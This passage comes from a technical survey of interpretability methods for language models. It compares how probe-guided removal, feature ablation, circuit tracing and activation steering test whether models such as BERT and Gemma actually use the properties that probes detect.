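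| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | Switches it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AlterRep | Switches it, using INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

When a property has two possible values, perfect removal would make the validation probe assign each a probability of 0.5. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the probe still assigned one value a probability of about 0.83 on average.

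AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each hidden state to the other side of their boundaries. In the two-dimensional example, it could move (2, 1) to (−2, 1) instead of (0, 1). Canby and colleagues suggest that this works better because "boy" has a real counterpart in "boys", whereas no English sentence has a subject without a number. A validation probe was not trained on neutral hidden states, so its output for one may be arbitrary. Low completeness could therefore be partly due to the way it is measured.

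BERT originally chose the right verb form in 98.6% of cases. With most settings, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. We would expect this if the last step uses the encoded grammatical number. However, no method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, and methods based on nonlinear probes did best in layers 1 to 9.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) addressed completeness with a removal method called LEACE, which changes the hidden states as little as possible while giving every class the same average. They prove that a linear probe trained with the usual loss then can't do better than one that ignores the hidden state. LEACE needs only one calculation instead of INLP's many rounds, and it changes the hidden states less.

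LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear probes. Suppose one class consists of the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes already average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. A nonlinear probe, or a later layer of the model, could still separate the classes by checking whether the two entries have the same sign. LEACE doesn't solve the problem of correlated features either. If the classes also differ on average in a feature that the model needs, making their averages equal changes that feature too.

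Another response is to do without probes. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, argue that a probe's boundary may differ from the one the model uses. To switch a subject from singular to plural, they adjust the hidden state in whatever direction most increases the likelihood of "are" relative to "is". They report higher reliability than earlier methods in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. This is useful for controlling a model but gives little evidence about what it normally uses, because a change chosen to favour "are" will do so whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number.

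### Copies the probe ignored

Removing information can also fail to show that a model uses it. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe a hidden state that contains the same grammatical information twice. The model uses the first copy, but a probe can be perfectly accurate using the second. An edit guided by this probe changes only the second copy, so the model's output stays the same.

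BERT seems to store information redundantly. Tucker and colleagues estimated how much information its hidden states contain about each word's depth in the syntax tree. The first half of a state's entries contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second half 2.6, and the whole state only 2.7. If the halves contained different information, the total would be close to 4.8.

To fix this, they hide a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, so that it can't depend on one copy of the information. They tried this on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [was/were] tall", where the right verb depends on whether the man saw the dog. Editing BERT's hidden states with ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on the choice of verb. Editing them with probes trained on 60% of the entries at a time had a much larger effect. Using this method,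 they also found signs that a BERT trained to answer questions uses syntax, where earlier work had found none.

INLP removes some copies of the information by repeating the projection until linear probes fail. But information can survive in nonlinear form or at other tokens. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, because those layers had largely restored what INLP removed. BERT's special tokens, such as separators, had kept their original states, which may have helped the later layers restore it. An unchanged output after such a removal is therefore weak evidence about whether the model used the property.

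### Which part of a probe's direction matters

Removing a whole direction treats everything a probe relies on as one thing. For the truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*, the researchers also removed individual features. The model was Gemma-2-9B, with instructions to answer falsely whether factual statements were true. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, rewrote each hidden state in layer 20 as a sum of a few active features out of 16,384. If feature $i$ has activity $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's score is approximately

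$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

The size of $w^\top d_i$ therefore measures how much weight the probe gives to feature $i$. The researchers ranked the features by this measure and separately by how strongly a small change in each feature affects the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 of each ranking had 12 features in common, which is about 20 times what chance would give but still a small minority.

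They then removed features from the hidden state and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings (16 to 54 features) | 13 to 27 |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6 |
| Random | 1 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't a sign of general breakdown. The comparison favors the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the output. But features at the top of the output ranking alone changed only about 5% of answers, so neither ranking is enough by itself. The difference was also smaller on statements not used in the rankings, where shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%.

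Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's behaviour, since removing it changed 18.1% of answers. However, the probe's coefficients do not show which particular features matter. The coefficients were also unstable, as in the neuron study by Cavus and colleagues. A logistic regression with a strong penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unpenalised version.

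Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This fits the idea that the features carry evidence for answering "True". The results come from one model, one layer and one kind of question.

### Tracing a probe's score

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses circuit tracing to trace a probe's score back through the model. This method approximates the feed-forward networks with sparse features and follows how these features contribute to a chosen number. Earlier work used it to explain why a model gives a high score to a particular next token. Palit and colleagues apply it to both the token's score and the probe's score, then remove the features that appear in one explanation, the other, or both.

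The table gives the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, how often the most likely next token changed:

| Probe | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

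A fourth probe, for reasoning, showed a similar pattern, with changes in 92% of cases when the output-only features were missing. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms encode a concept and produce the output.

The shared features make that separation look less clear. For toxicity and truthfulness, removing them lowers the probe's score more than removing the probe-only features does, and it often changes the next token too. For truthfulness, they account for nearly all of the score. The comparison also doesn't include random feature sets of the same size, and the output-only sets are 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets.

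The next token is a poor test of whether a model uses the information a probe found. After a quotation from a harassment report, the model might continue with "removed", and the features that detect toxicity may have little to do with that word. They could still matter if someone asked whether the quotation was offensive. *Decodability is Not Causality* has a better test, because its model was answering a question about the property the probe detects.

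Circuit tracing is more useful for showing what a probe responds to. Two features in the first layer, which respond to slurs and insults, supply much of the toxicity probe's score. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responds to place names, probably because many statements in the training data are about cities. The most informative feature for sentiment is equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. Such cues are hard to spot from accuracy alone, and they have misled truth probes before.

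### Steering along a probe's direction

Researchers can also shift a model's activations along a direction instead of removing it. Inference-Time Intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to separate true answers from false ones. It then selects the heads with the most accurate probes and shifts those heads' outputs towards the "true" side while the model generates text. In Alpaca, an early chat model, this raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%.

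This shows that the later layers respond to the directions, but not that the model ordinarily relies on them, because the push can produce states that never occur in normal use. Pushing along a direction might change the model's answers a great deal even if the model's state hardly varies along that direction from one ordinary question to the next. Removing the direction would then change little.

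Because the method adjusts what heads pass on and not where they attend, it provides no direct evidence about probes on attention weights.

### What carries over to attention features

Applying the projection formula to the 336 numbers that Sentinel's probe receives would ruin the probe without affecting the language model, which never uses that list of numbers. To test whether the model uses the information the probe found, one would have to change the attention weights themselves while the model runs, and one can't tell from the probe how to change them.

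In the earlier example with two heads, the probe's sum was 4A − 2B − 1. Reducing head A's share of attention by 0.1 would lower the sum by 0.4, and so would raising head B's by 0.2, but the two changes could have quite different effects on the model. With 336 heads, there are many more ways to lower the sum. A change in an early layer also alters the hidden states that later heads use to compute their attention.

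Because queries and keys are computed from hidden states, researchers can remove a property from the hidden states and then recompute the attention weights. A change in the attention features would show that the encoded property helps determine where the heads attend, but not that the model's answer depends on that attention.

Masking the heads with the largest coefficients has the same two problems as removing a direction. It may worsen the model's performance for reasons unrelated to the sentence containing the answer, and if it has no effect, other heads may have supplied the same information.

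Researchers can also edit the text, which doesn't require finding a direction to remove from the model's representations. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) changes one grammatical property of a sentence and adjusts only the words that must agree with it. In Spanish, "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer, male) becomes "la programadora talentosa". Probes that predicted gender from a whole sentence's representation were over 90% accurate on ordinary text but only about 60% accurate once the data included edited sentences. Ordinary sentences evidently contain other cues to gender, and the editing makes those cues less reliable. The same edits would work for a probe on attention weights, but they test what the probe detects, not whether the model uses it.

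A separate experiment can also test what a model uses. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory. A probe on hidden states in layer 18 predicted, with an AUROC of 0.760, whether changing the detail would lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The researchers then switched off four attention heads in layer 16 on 20 groups of problems where the effect was strong. This reversed an average of 187% of the drop in confidence, whereas random changes of the same size reversed 2%. The causal evidence is about those four heads and doesn't depend on the probe's coefficients.

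### Comparing models

If syntax probes measure knowledge that models use, models with more accurate probes should handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover grammatical trees from hidden states. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "the bridges open" and "the bridges opens". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

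None of the three probes significantly predicted the models' scores on BLiMP. The best-fitting probe had a p-value of 0.117 and an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With only 32 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the data rule out a close relationship but not a moderate one.

Across 13 areas of grammar, the only significant result was for words such as "himself" and "herself", which have to agree with the noun they refer to. Two of the three probes predicted performance there. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because a control probe with no grammatical task, trained only to recover how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, could also predict one of the grammar scores. The control can succeed simply because some models have better hidden states in general.

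A weak correlation across models doesn't show that any particular model ignores syntax. All 32 might encode enough syntax for these short sentences but differ in how well they apply it. A strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the models use syntax either, since better models may score higher on both tests for unrelated reasons.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the two measures on individual sentences. For subject–verb agreement, they checked whether the probe linked the verb to its subject, a link the model would need to choose the right verb form. Success on this link coincided with success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.
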